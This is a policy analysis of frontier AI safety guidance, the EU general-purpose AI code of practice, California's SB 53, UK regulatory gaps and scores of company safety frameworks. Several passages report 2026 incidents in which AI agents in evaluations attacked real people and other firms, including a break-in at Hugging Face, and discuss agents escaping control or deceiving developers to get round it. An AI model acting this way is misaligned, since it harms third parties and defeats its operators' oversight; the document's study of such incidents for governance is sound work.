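| Preventing misuse | Principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse | February 2025 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | A protocol for experiments that try to draw out a model's full abilities | July 2025 |
| Reporting vulnerabilities | A study, with the National Cyber Security Centre, of how far disclosure methods from cyber security suit AI | September 2025 |
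| Data input controls | A test of whether filtering the training data of open biological models is an effective safeguard | October 2026 |

The last of these shows what a revision can add. Three years after officials suggested such filtering, the institute tested it on protein models whose weights anyone can download. Filtering worked and was selective, but the protection might not survive further training. That finding is much more useful to a policy writer than the original suggestion.

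By mid-2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had also chosen this form. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) was the third in a series of technical reports, each covering one part of a safety framework.

The international network of government AI institutes did the same in its first best practice document, which it completed in July 2026. The network began in 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. They wrote the document for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test developers' models. As the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, the document has four parts:

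- deciding what an evaluation is for and choosing suitable benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks;
- making results comparable between evaluations;
- improving capability elicitation step by step;
- running the evaluation, keeping logs and finding errors.

METR found capability elicitation less often than any other element in company policies, so the network chose to address a real weakness. None of the guidance's four parts is about thresholds or pausing. The members presented their guidance as a complement to an earlier document from NIST, the US standards agency.

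Narrow documents are easier to revise, because specialists can update the advice on elicitation without reopening an argument about watermarks. Their readers are also easier to identify, since an evaluator and a board member need different advice. By 2025 drafters had more practice to describe and could rely less on proposals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers had begun experimenting with safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting) and with analyses of incidents.

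The drawback is that nobody maintains the full list of practices. None of the titles in the institute's list of posts concerns watermarking, and a reader can't tell whether officials have dropped the practice, consider it settled or have left it to someone else. A manual for evaluators also doesn't replace the 2023 paper as a guide for people reading company policies. METR's comparison partly fills that role, and because METR issues dated versions under the same title, readers can see what has changed. The UK government could have done something similar with little effort by publishing a page stating which of its 2023 practices it still recommends and where to find newer advice on each.

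### When the tests themselves went wrong

The move to narrow guidance had therefore started well before the summer of 2026. Incidents that year made it more urgent and changed its subject.

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken "sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had given them internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most testing around the start of October. The institute described the incident as one of several across the sector, including the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face.

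These incidents exposed a problem with the older advice. UK officials had advised testing models without their safeguards, which makes a test more informative, as does giving the model realistic tools. But a capable model with fewer safeguards and more tools can also do more damage during the test. The 2023 guidance treats evaluation mainly as a way to find danger. To test realistically without letting the model reach the outside world, developers need more than a one-line practice about access; they need detailed advice from people who run such tests.

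On 12 October, the AI Security Institute published its view of the practices that developers most urgently needed. It wrote that AI progress had outpaced some existing ways of managing risk, especially as risks were emerging "earlier, during AI development itself". Three weeks earlier, the Prime Minister had promised at the United Nations to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely, and the institute's post was partly a plan for keeping that promise. The post is closer to a work programme than to finished guidance, and the institute presented it as a contribution to an industry-wide effort.

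The American document is more complete. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The practices are arranged in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. NIST's AI centre wrote the document with the National Security Agency's AI centre and CISA, the agency responsible for protecting US infrastructure from cyber attacks.

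The agencies refer to these systems as "super intelligence", but their definition of an agent includes ones that already exist, since it covers any generative model with software that lets it use tools and act towards a goal. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. If a hacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies do not treat the trick as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent was following somebody's instructions. They also define near misses, so that a company can learn from an escape that almost happened.

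The agencies could be this precise because the subject is small and they had NIST's existing cybersecurity framework to build on. They linked the practices to that framework, which many security teams already use. They also numbered the document version 1.0 and identified areas for future work, such as a scoring system for incident severity, so readers know which parts are unfinished.

### Who was in the room

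Civil society had a smaller visible part in these documents than in the EU's code.

| Document | Written by | Written for | Visible part played by civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues, February 2025 | Three named researchers | Readers and writers of safety frameworks | They say they summarise the thinking of companies, governments and researchers |
| International network, July 2026 | Institutes from ten members | Third-party evaluators | Some organisations attended the Seoul meeting that coincided with the document's completion |
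| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Three US government bodies | Organisations that train or test agents | The agencies mention no consultation in their introduction |
| AI Security Institute, October 2026 | The institute | Frontier developers | The institute names industry and governments as partners, "and beyond" |

Any of these authors may have sought advice privately. But attending a meeting after the guidance is complete is closer to being informed than to being consulted. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on the same day as the institute's October post, had a similar gap. In it, officials promised to work out the details of measures such as near-miss reporting with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, but did not mention the people an incident might harm.

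The institute's position makes this more of a problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. That gives it a reason not to ask too much of them. MPs want to give it statutory powers, but wider consultation would help in the meantime. If unions and rights groups had publicly asked for a demanding practice, the institute could include it without appearing to be the only one pushing for it.

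### Fast and narrow, or slow and wide

The best argument for having a few specialists write the guidance is that it is needed quickly. The American agencies published their practices about two months after the British institute reported its incident, while the EU took more than eleven months to produce its code. On the EU's timetable, advice on controlling agents during tests would have arrived in about July 2027, and companies would have kept testing increasingly capable agents in the meantime. Publishing in October was probably better than waiting until the following summer, even if the wait would have turned mediocre advice into excellent advice.

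Few people have run tests of this kind, and a large plenary would not have added many more. Some details are also unsafe to discuss widely, since a full account of how an agent got past its controls could help somebody repeat it. Canada's AI institute made a related argument in July that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help people misuse models. Finally, mistakes in voluntary guidance are fairly easy to correct, since the agencies can publish a version 1.1 if a practice turns out badly.

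The best argument on the other side is that technical documents also settle questions that aren't technical. Three of the ten American practices are about coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. Someone whose accounts an agent has attacked will have a view on how soon the company should tell them, which is as relevant as an engineer's. Whoever writes the severity scores will also have to decide whether a small harm to a thousand strangers is worse than a serious breach of the company's own systems. Specialists can easily make such a choice without noticing, as the EU's drafters may have done with the words "large-scale".

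Guidance written quickly can also last longer than intended. Companies build their procedures around the first version and then have a reason to resist changes. Publishing first and consulting later is therefore a good plan only if the consultation takes place. If the British institute's best practice later informs formal standards, a decision that a few people made in a hurry could become hard to revise.

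Gathering a broad range of views doesn't always take a year. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which grew out of a meeting in May and came out in July. Its steering committee included academics, the head of the developers' industry body, the campaigner Max Tegmark and researchers from several Chinese institutions, although China doesn't belong to the international network. But the contributors spoke only for themselves, which is much quicker than getting organisations to approve a text. A varied group of experts may also leave out people whom AI has harmed.

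A reviser could avoid much of the conflict by treating the parts of a document differently. Specialists could write the advice on containing and monitoring agents in a few weeks and correct it as they learn more. The reviser could publish the parts about severity, notification and public disclosure at the same time, but as provisional text, with a fixed comment period and a date on which they lapse unless the reviser has published a reply to the comments. Without that date, the reviser could keep postponing the reply for more urgent work. The American agencies have left the severity scores for later, so they could try this approach there without affecting anything they have already published.

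## Turning guidance into codes and laws

Mistakes in voluntary guidance become harder to correct once a law depends on it. Lawmakers have used three main methods to give legal force to practices that companies first adopted voluntarily. The EU imposed broad duties and approved a code that companies can follow to show they have met those duties. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content. The third method, which the EU and California both also use in different words, is to refer to standards or "best practice" without fixing their content, so that the duty changes as the industry does.

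In the findings at the start of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's legislators acknowledged that major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They made frameworks compulsory because not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

### What the EU code requires of a framework

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced ones. The chairs drafted that chapter assuming it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

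A company that signs this chapter commits to writing a framework that covers:

- the points in a model's life at which it will run quick tests, set for example by time or by the amount of computing power used in training;
- how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will need at each level of risk;
- when it expects to have a model that passes the highest level any of its models has reached so far;
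- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead;
- who is responsible for what, and how the company will update the framework.

The forecast is an unusual item, but it is useful because officials can later check how well the company understood its own progress. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

The code calls thresholds "risk tiers". Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer in the earlier example tests its models on ten practice networks. If its current model breaks into two, it could set one tier at three break-ins and another at six. A later model that broke into four would need the safeguards for the lower tier. Once a model broke into six, the developer would have to add a higher tier, because the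 model would have reached both existing ones.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may underestimate the model, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may get around the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, the developer goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

Companies have to use tiers for the four risks the code specifies, including cyber attacks. For any other risk, such as discrimination, they can use different criteria if tiers don't suit it. They can also express their estimate of a risk as a single word like "moderate". A company could therefore have precisely measurable tiers and still be vague about how likely a disaster is.

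Signatories also promise a "state-of-the-art" framework. The drafters defined the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, which they defined as the methods providers accept as the best available. Tests, risk models and risk estimates must be at least state of the art. Safeguards need only be "appropriate", which can include ordinary best practice, although the drafters added that appropriate measures will "often" have to be state of the art. The wording is still stricter about measuring risk than about reducing it, which seems backwards.

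The company makes the first judgement about what counts as state of the art this year, since no list defines it, and has to justify that judgement if the EU's AI Office asks. The office could use these requests to raise standards steadily if it has enough staff, but would probably accept most explanations otherwise. The chairs evidently worried about understaffing, since they endorsed a call for 100 people in the AI safety unit.

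The AI Office gets much more information than the public. A company that signs the code must give the office its full framework within five business days of approving it. For each new model, the company must also submit a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning, with at least five randomly chosen samples from every relevant test. It must review its framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it. But it only has to publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks. Mistral AI, which signed the code but has no framework on METR's public list, could have one that only officials have seen.

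### Signatories, Meta and the first investigations

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 signatories as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list.

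The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies get. But under the objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainties for developers, went far beyond the AI Act, and would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe. Companies that decline to sign lose legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), but signing also creates uncertainty, because a signatory makes dozens of specific promises and can't be sure how officials will interpret each one. Kaplan was also right that the code is far more detailed than the Act, though that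 is hard to avoid because the code's purpose is to turn a few broad duties into steps that a company can carry out.

Meta still has to obey the Act, which became a more pressing matter in October 2026, when it announced Muse Wonder, a model it says matches ChatGPT and Claude. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, which affects how it files in Europe.

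The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, get access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. At €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

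The first test of these powers involves two companies that signed, OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that officials were looking into incidents at the two companies, whose agents had hacked other firms. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

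It isn't clear that the Act applies to these incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers them because they happened during testing. Constantin (2026) describes the dispute in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The answer matters well beyond these two companies because signatories of the code promise to manage risk throughout development, before a model reaches the market. If the lawyers are right, the law supports that promise much less than its wording suggests, and least of all during testing, when the 2026 incidents happened.

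### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyber attack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. The framework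 must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices";
2. defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
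6. updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure through internal governance that all this happens;
10. managing risks from its own use of its models, including models that get round oversight.

Most of these subjects also appear in METR's list of common elements, so a developer that already had a full framework had less to add. The last one is newer, and the law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

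The first item requires a developer to describe its approach to incorporating standards and industry practice, but it doesn't name any standard, specify which ones are good enough, or define what counts as a consensus. A developer could probably comply by listing the standards it follows and explaining why it doesn't follow others. Leaving the standards open keeps the law from tying everyone to an outdated test, but the companies that would have to follow an industry consensus are also the ones that form it.

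Another part of SB 53 can give guidance much more direct force. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal "guidance document" on incident reporting if its requirements are at least about as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but it breaks California law if it makes that choice and doesn't comply. The practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 include notifying the government of incidents, so guidance like theirs might one day qualify if the state found its requirements strict enough.

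A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false statements about following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For a company with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue. The amount is trivial for the largest developers, who would probably care more about the embarrassment of losing in court.

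The penalty gives a company's lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises. Under SB 53, a delay like Anthropic's three-day overrun on its evaluations could count as a violation, although surely a minor one. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could loosen a rule and rely on the change for almost a month before telling the public.

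Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks inspired by SB 53, according to Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify*. New York's RAISE Act is stricter in some respects. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties could reach $3 million for repeated violations, and the state would create an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. A developer that operates in both states will probably follow the shorter deadline everywhere.

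### Setting thresholds in advance, from 2023 to 2026

One practice appears in the UK guidance, the EU code and SB 53, so readers can compare the three to see what became firmer from guidance to code to law.

| | UK guidance (2023) | EU code (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to set thresholds? | No, officials recommend it | Yes, if it signs and has a model with systemic risk | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
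| How precise must they be? | Several observers should agree on whether a model has met one | Measurable, with at least one not yet reached | The company describes how it defines and assesses them |
| Who chooses the level? | The company, preferably after consulting outsiders | The company, which must justify its choice | The company |
| What happens when a model reaches one? | The company goes ahead only with the agreed mitigations | The company goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The company does what its framework says |
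| Who sees them? | The company "may" publish them | The AI Office sees everything, the public perhaps a summary | The public, apart from redactions |
| What if the company ignores them? | Nothing | The Commission may find that it has broken the AI Act | A penalty of up to $1 million |

The duty to set thresholds and the consequences of ignoring them became much firmer, but companies remained almost as free to choose the level. In the example of the ten practice networks, a cautious developer might set its threshold at three break-ins and a careless one at nine. Under the UK guidance, nobody could have stopped the careless developer. In the EU, it would have to explain to the AI Office why eight break-ins were acceptable, which would be difficult. In California, it could publish the figure and fully comply with its own framework. If the cautious developer released even one model that had scored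 three without adding the promised safeguards, the Attorney General would have a stronger case against it than against the careless one.

Later rules only partly kept the UK guidance's standard of agreement between observers. "Measurable" comes close, but two people can measure the same thing and still disagree about what the result means. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a developer could meet its threshold requirement with wording like "meaningful" or "significantly help". The law is firmer than the UK guidance in requiring companies to have thresholds, but less demanding about their quality.

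CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable under the EU code. It says defining risk tiers beforehand is critical because this stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. That is mostly right, but a company can still update its framework when a model turns out to be more dangerous than it had hoped. It would have to record how and why it changed the framework and show the new version to the AI Office within days. Officials would then have good grounds to question the change, even though the code doesn't forbid it.

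### Do these laws let companies write their own rules?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that a handful of powerful developers write their own safeguards "with virtually no oversight". It proposes that government agencies and national laboratories instead define, within six months, a common scale of AI hazards and the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, as they already do in large banks and nuclear power plants.

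The description fits SB 53 fairly well. A company with a modest framework has fewer commitments it could break, and the law doesn't require the framework's thresholds to be adequate.

Singer and colleagues reply in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026) that companies hold much of the expertise that detailed rules would need. SB 53 therefore, they argue, lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose these and the evidence behind them. Government bodies verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules later.

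California had good reason not to fix the thresholds itself in 2025. The leading companies defined even the word "High" differently, and officials had no strong evidence for preferring one definition. Six months also seems short for a government to write a hazard scale, since the chairs of the EU code spent nine months drafting a text that left the tiers to companies. Publication has benefits too. All large developers now have to cover the same ten subjects, so readers can compare them, and a company that lies about its compliance risks a penalty.

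But the reply works only if the law produces the evidence, and SB 53 has large gaps. The most important is in its definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

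The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 apparently injured nobody, so on a plain reading of California's law, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in to the state only if the model had also deceived the company in this way. Singer and colleagues cite unauthorised access to external databases as an example of a hypothetical risk that has become real, but the law they defend might not have required anyone to report such a case. They seem aware of the problem, since they write that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

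Verification under SB 53 is also limited. The law doesn't give any state agency the right to test a model. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could comply while rarely using them. The state depends on the documents companies send it and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests, so outside researchers will have to rely mostly on an anonymised annual summary of incidents, which the state will publish from January 2027.

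Finally, nothing in SB 53 requires lawmakers to use the evidence. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who the law covers, but it has no similar duty to reconsider what a framework must contain. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "should not be" the final chapter, and their argument depends on that being true. It is reasonable to let companies write their own rules for a few years to learn from them, but without a date for the next step, this arrangement could easily become permanent.

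The report discloses that some of the people behind it have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins are now at the funder Coefficient Giving, and Marta Ziosi is at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Cuéllar was also partly assessing his own idea, because he had co-led the group that first proposed the "trust but verify" approach for California.

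These moves are a reason to check the report's claims against the statute, especially since the approach suits large developers better than most alternatives do. They don't make the argument wrong, and the report disclosed them. The California Legislature's analysis also names three advocacy groups, rather than companies, as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

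### Ten gaps in the UK

The UK still has no law on frontier AI safety. In *Guardrails for growth*, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The EU and California have rules that cover some of these gaps.

| Gap in the UK | EU (AI Act and code) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Four specified risks; companies set the tiers | A definition of catastrophic risk; companies set the thresholds |
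| Legal powers to get access to models | Yes | No |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Companies describe how they use outsiders |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Signatories manage risk throughout development | Frameworks must cover internal use |
| Evidence of safety before release | A detailed report to the AI Office | A published summary of risk assessments |
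| Mandatory incident reporting | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Yes | No |
| Safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing weights | Staged access is one option | Nothing specific |
| Liability and redress | Fines | Penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek |
| Protection for whistleblowers | General EU law, which the code's chairs thought had gaps | Protection for staff who deal with serious risks |

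Copying California would leave the UK without two of the powers its MPs most clearly wanted: access to models and the ability to stop a release. The EU's approach would fill more of the gaps but still let companies choose their own risk tiers. The committee wanted to go further than either on this point. It wrote that the government, "accountable to Parliament", must decide which risks society should accept. In 2023, officials had thought companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them.

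The MPs didn't think a single law would be enough, and suggested five approaches that might all be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would be the biggest departure from the existing laws, because a company could breach that duty even if it fully complied with a weak framework.

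The government has not committed to any intervention or ruled any out. In September 2026, eight weeks before the committee published its report, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote to its chair that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### What the companies propose

The largest developers now say they want regulation, but they disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals from five of them.

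Anthropic goes furthest, calling for a new agency that can test frontier models and block any that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It also suggests assigning outside assessors to companies at random so that developers can't choose friendly ones. OpenAI would expand the existing federal testing centre but doesn't address whether the centre could halt a release. OpenAI also wants every state law to require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits.

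Google proposes a new body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Developers would self-certify each significantly more capable model to this body before releasing it. Outside firms would audit companies annually, focusing at first on whether each company had followed its own stated process. This focus is close to the principle behind SB 53 and has the same weakness, because a company that followed an undemanding process would pass.

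Meta rejects review before release and argues that a delay of even a month could make the United States lose its lead. It would instead lend the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continues. Officials might learn a lot this way, perhaps more than from a last-minute test, but they would have no clear way to act on anything alarming they found.

By 2023, Microsoft had suggested licensing the most capable models. In *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, it calls for mandatory government testing of frontier-defining models before release. It also wants legislators to decide in advance, much as companies do in their safety frameworks, what the government may do as risks grow, from asking for more information to restricting access to computing power.

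These are opening positions, and a company risks little by supporting a law that may never pass. Anthropic's framework lists recommendations for the whole industry that the company won't follow alone. A binding law would remove its reason for holding back, so its response to a specific bill containing those recommendations would help show how serious its support is.

### Capture and the burden on smaller developers

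Critics often use "regulatory capture" for two fears. One is that large companies will persuade governments to adopt weak rules, as campaigners believe happened with the EU code. The other is that large companies will support expensive rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A law could easily have both faults if it required a lot of paperwork without limiting what anyone does.

The fear about competitors has a simple economic basis. If writing a framework, testing models and paying auditors cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records a House of Lords debate in which one speaker warned against letting the largest technology firms "throttle" the smaller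 innovators on whom future growth would depend. The speaker was also concerned that the UK's Technology Secretary had advocated treating the largest firms like nation states. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, some competitors have also pushed back against the leading companies' latest proposals.

California uses a revenue threshold to exempt smaller frontier developers from the framework requirement. They still have to publish basic information about each new model and report critical incidents, but the penalty clause refers only to large developers. The EU allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, but its definition of an advanced model is a bigger problem for them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's compute threshold. The chairs of the code warned that hundreds of models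 could exceed the EU threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, duties that the chairs wrote for perhaps fifteen companies would apply to many more.

These exemptions make the fear about competitors a much less persuasive argument against SB 53, since the main duties would apply to a start-up only if its revenues exceeded half a billion dollars. The exemptions do not fix weak rules, and they add a risk, because a company with low revenues can still have a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

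## Checking policies and conduct against guidance

California and the EU leave companies to write most of their own rules, so it matters that outsiders check what the companies have written and whether they act on it. Researchers, campaigners and a state attorney general have tried to do this. When one of them reports that a company "follows the guidance", they could mean that its policy meets the guidance, that the company follows its policy, or that it behaves this way because of the guidance.

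These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a company while another is false. Anthropic's first scaling policy matched much of the UK guidance of October 2023, but it came out five weeks earlier, so the guidance can't have caused it. A company with an undemanding policy can follow it perfectly and still do little of what officials recommended.

### Scoring the replies of October 2023

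Fifteen researchers compared company policies with the UK guidance almost as soon as it came out. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published their results. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues explain that the group scored six companies' replies on the 42 practices in the guidance. A reply earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

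| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | Data input controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | Security controls and misuse |

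The points can be calculated from the percentages, with each point worth about 1.2 percentage points. Only one point separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the three companies would have tied if reviewers had changed one of OpenAI's scores from "maybe meets" to "meets". The 29-point gap between Anthropic and Meta is much too large to explain this way.

Very different policies can also get the same total score. A company that "maybe" met all 42 practices would score 50%, and so would a company that fully met 21 and ignored the rest.

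The bigger problem is that every practice had the same weight. Officials listed seven practices under responsible capability scaling, worth 14 points in all. A company that followed none of them, and so had no thresholds, no safeguards tied to them and no preparations to pause, could still score 70 out of 84 (83%) with full marks on everything else, slightly better than Anthropic.

The reviewers described the 42 practices as ones that companies "should be following", although officials had offered them as a menu. Some low marks may therefore reflect choices that the guidance allowed. Meta's low marks are a partial example, because it publishes the weights of its models, and officials acknowledged in the guidance that developers who do this can't use many of the methods for preventing misuse. But officials described this as a drawback of publishing weights and didn't excuse companies from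 dealing with it, so the low score is still informative.

All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that its wording was too broad and suggested tightening it in a future edition.

The review is most useful as a baseline. The companies published their replies on the same day as the detailed guidance, so the scores mostly reflect what they already did or were already willing to promise. The six companies averaged about 69%, so a similar company that scored 70% today might not have changed anything in response to the guidance.

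### A closer reading of Anthropic's policy

The reviewers thought Anthropic did particularly well on responsible capability scaling, because it was the only company that had published a policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was harder to please. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* compares that policy with the UK guidance on the same subject and recommends four changes:

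- define verifiable risk thresholds, based on how much risk society tolerates from other industries;
- set thresholds for particular kinds of misuse, such as biological and cyber, rather than for misuse in general;
- state when the company will alert the government to a risk;
- commit to outside scrutiny of both the test methods and the results.

On thresholds, IAPS looked at how other industries treat events that kill at least 1,000 people, which was Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. The highest rate that regulators and experts would tolerate ranged from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The rates they considered "broadly acceptable" were generally a hundred times lower. IAPS thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than either range.

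It also recommended that Anthropic measure the risk a model adds in absolute terms, not as a percentage increase. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million without the model, a model that doubles it adds another 1 in a million. If the chance is already 1 in 1,000, a model that raises it by only 10% adds 1 in 10,000. A threshold of "doubling the risk" would flag only the first model, even though the second adds a hundred times as much risk.

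IAPS is right about the logic, but its numbers would be hard to use. The tolerable range spans a factor of a million, so a company could pick a convenient figure within it, and nobody can reliably estimate such small probabilities for a new kind of technology. IAPS partly recognised this problem, since it wanted a government or industry body to work out standard thresholds.

The two assessments are compatible. Anthropic earned points in the rapid review for having thresholds, but those thresholds may still have been too high. Judging whether an item in a policy is good enough takes longer than checking that it is there, because it requires an argument about how much risk is acceptable.

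Anthropic has since partly followed two of the recommendations. Its current policy has separate thresholds for different risks and provides for some outside review. The company has made less progress on measurable thresholds. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, still advised it to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

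### Twelve frameworks against a stricter standard

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a far more detailed assessment. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk management, compared twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with its assessment can see exactly where.

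Wording matters a lot under this method. A company that "may consider" pausing gets a lower score than one that promises to pause.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.
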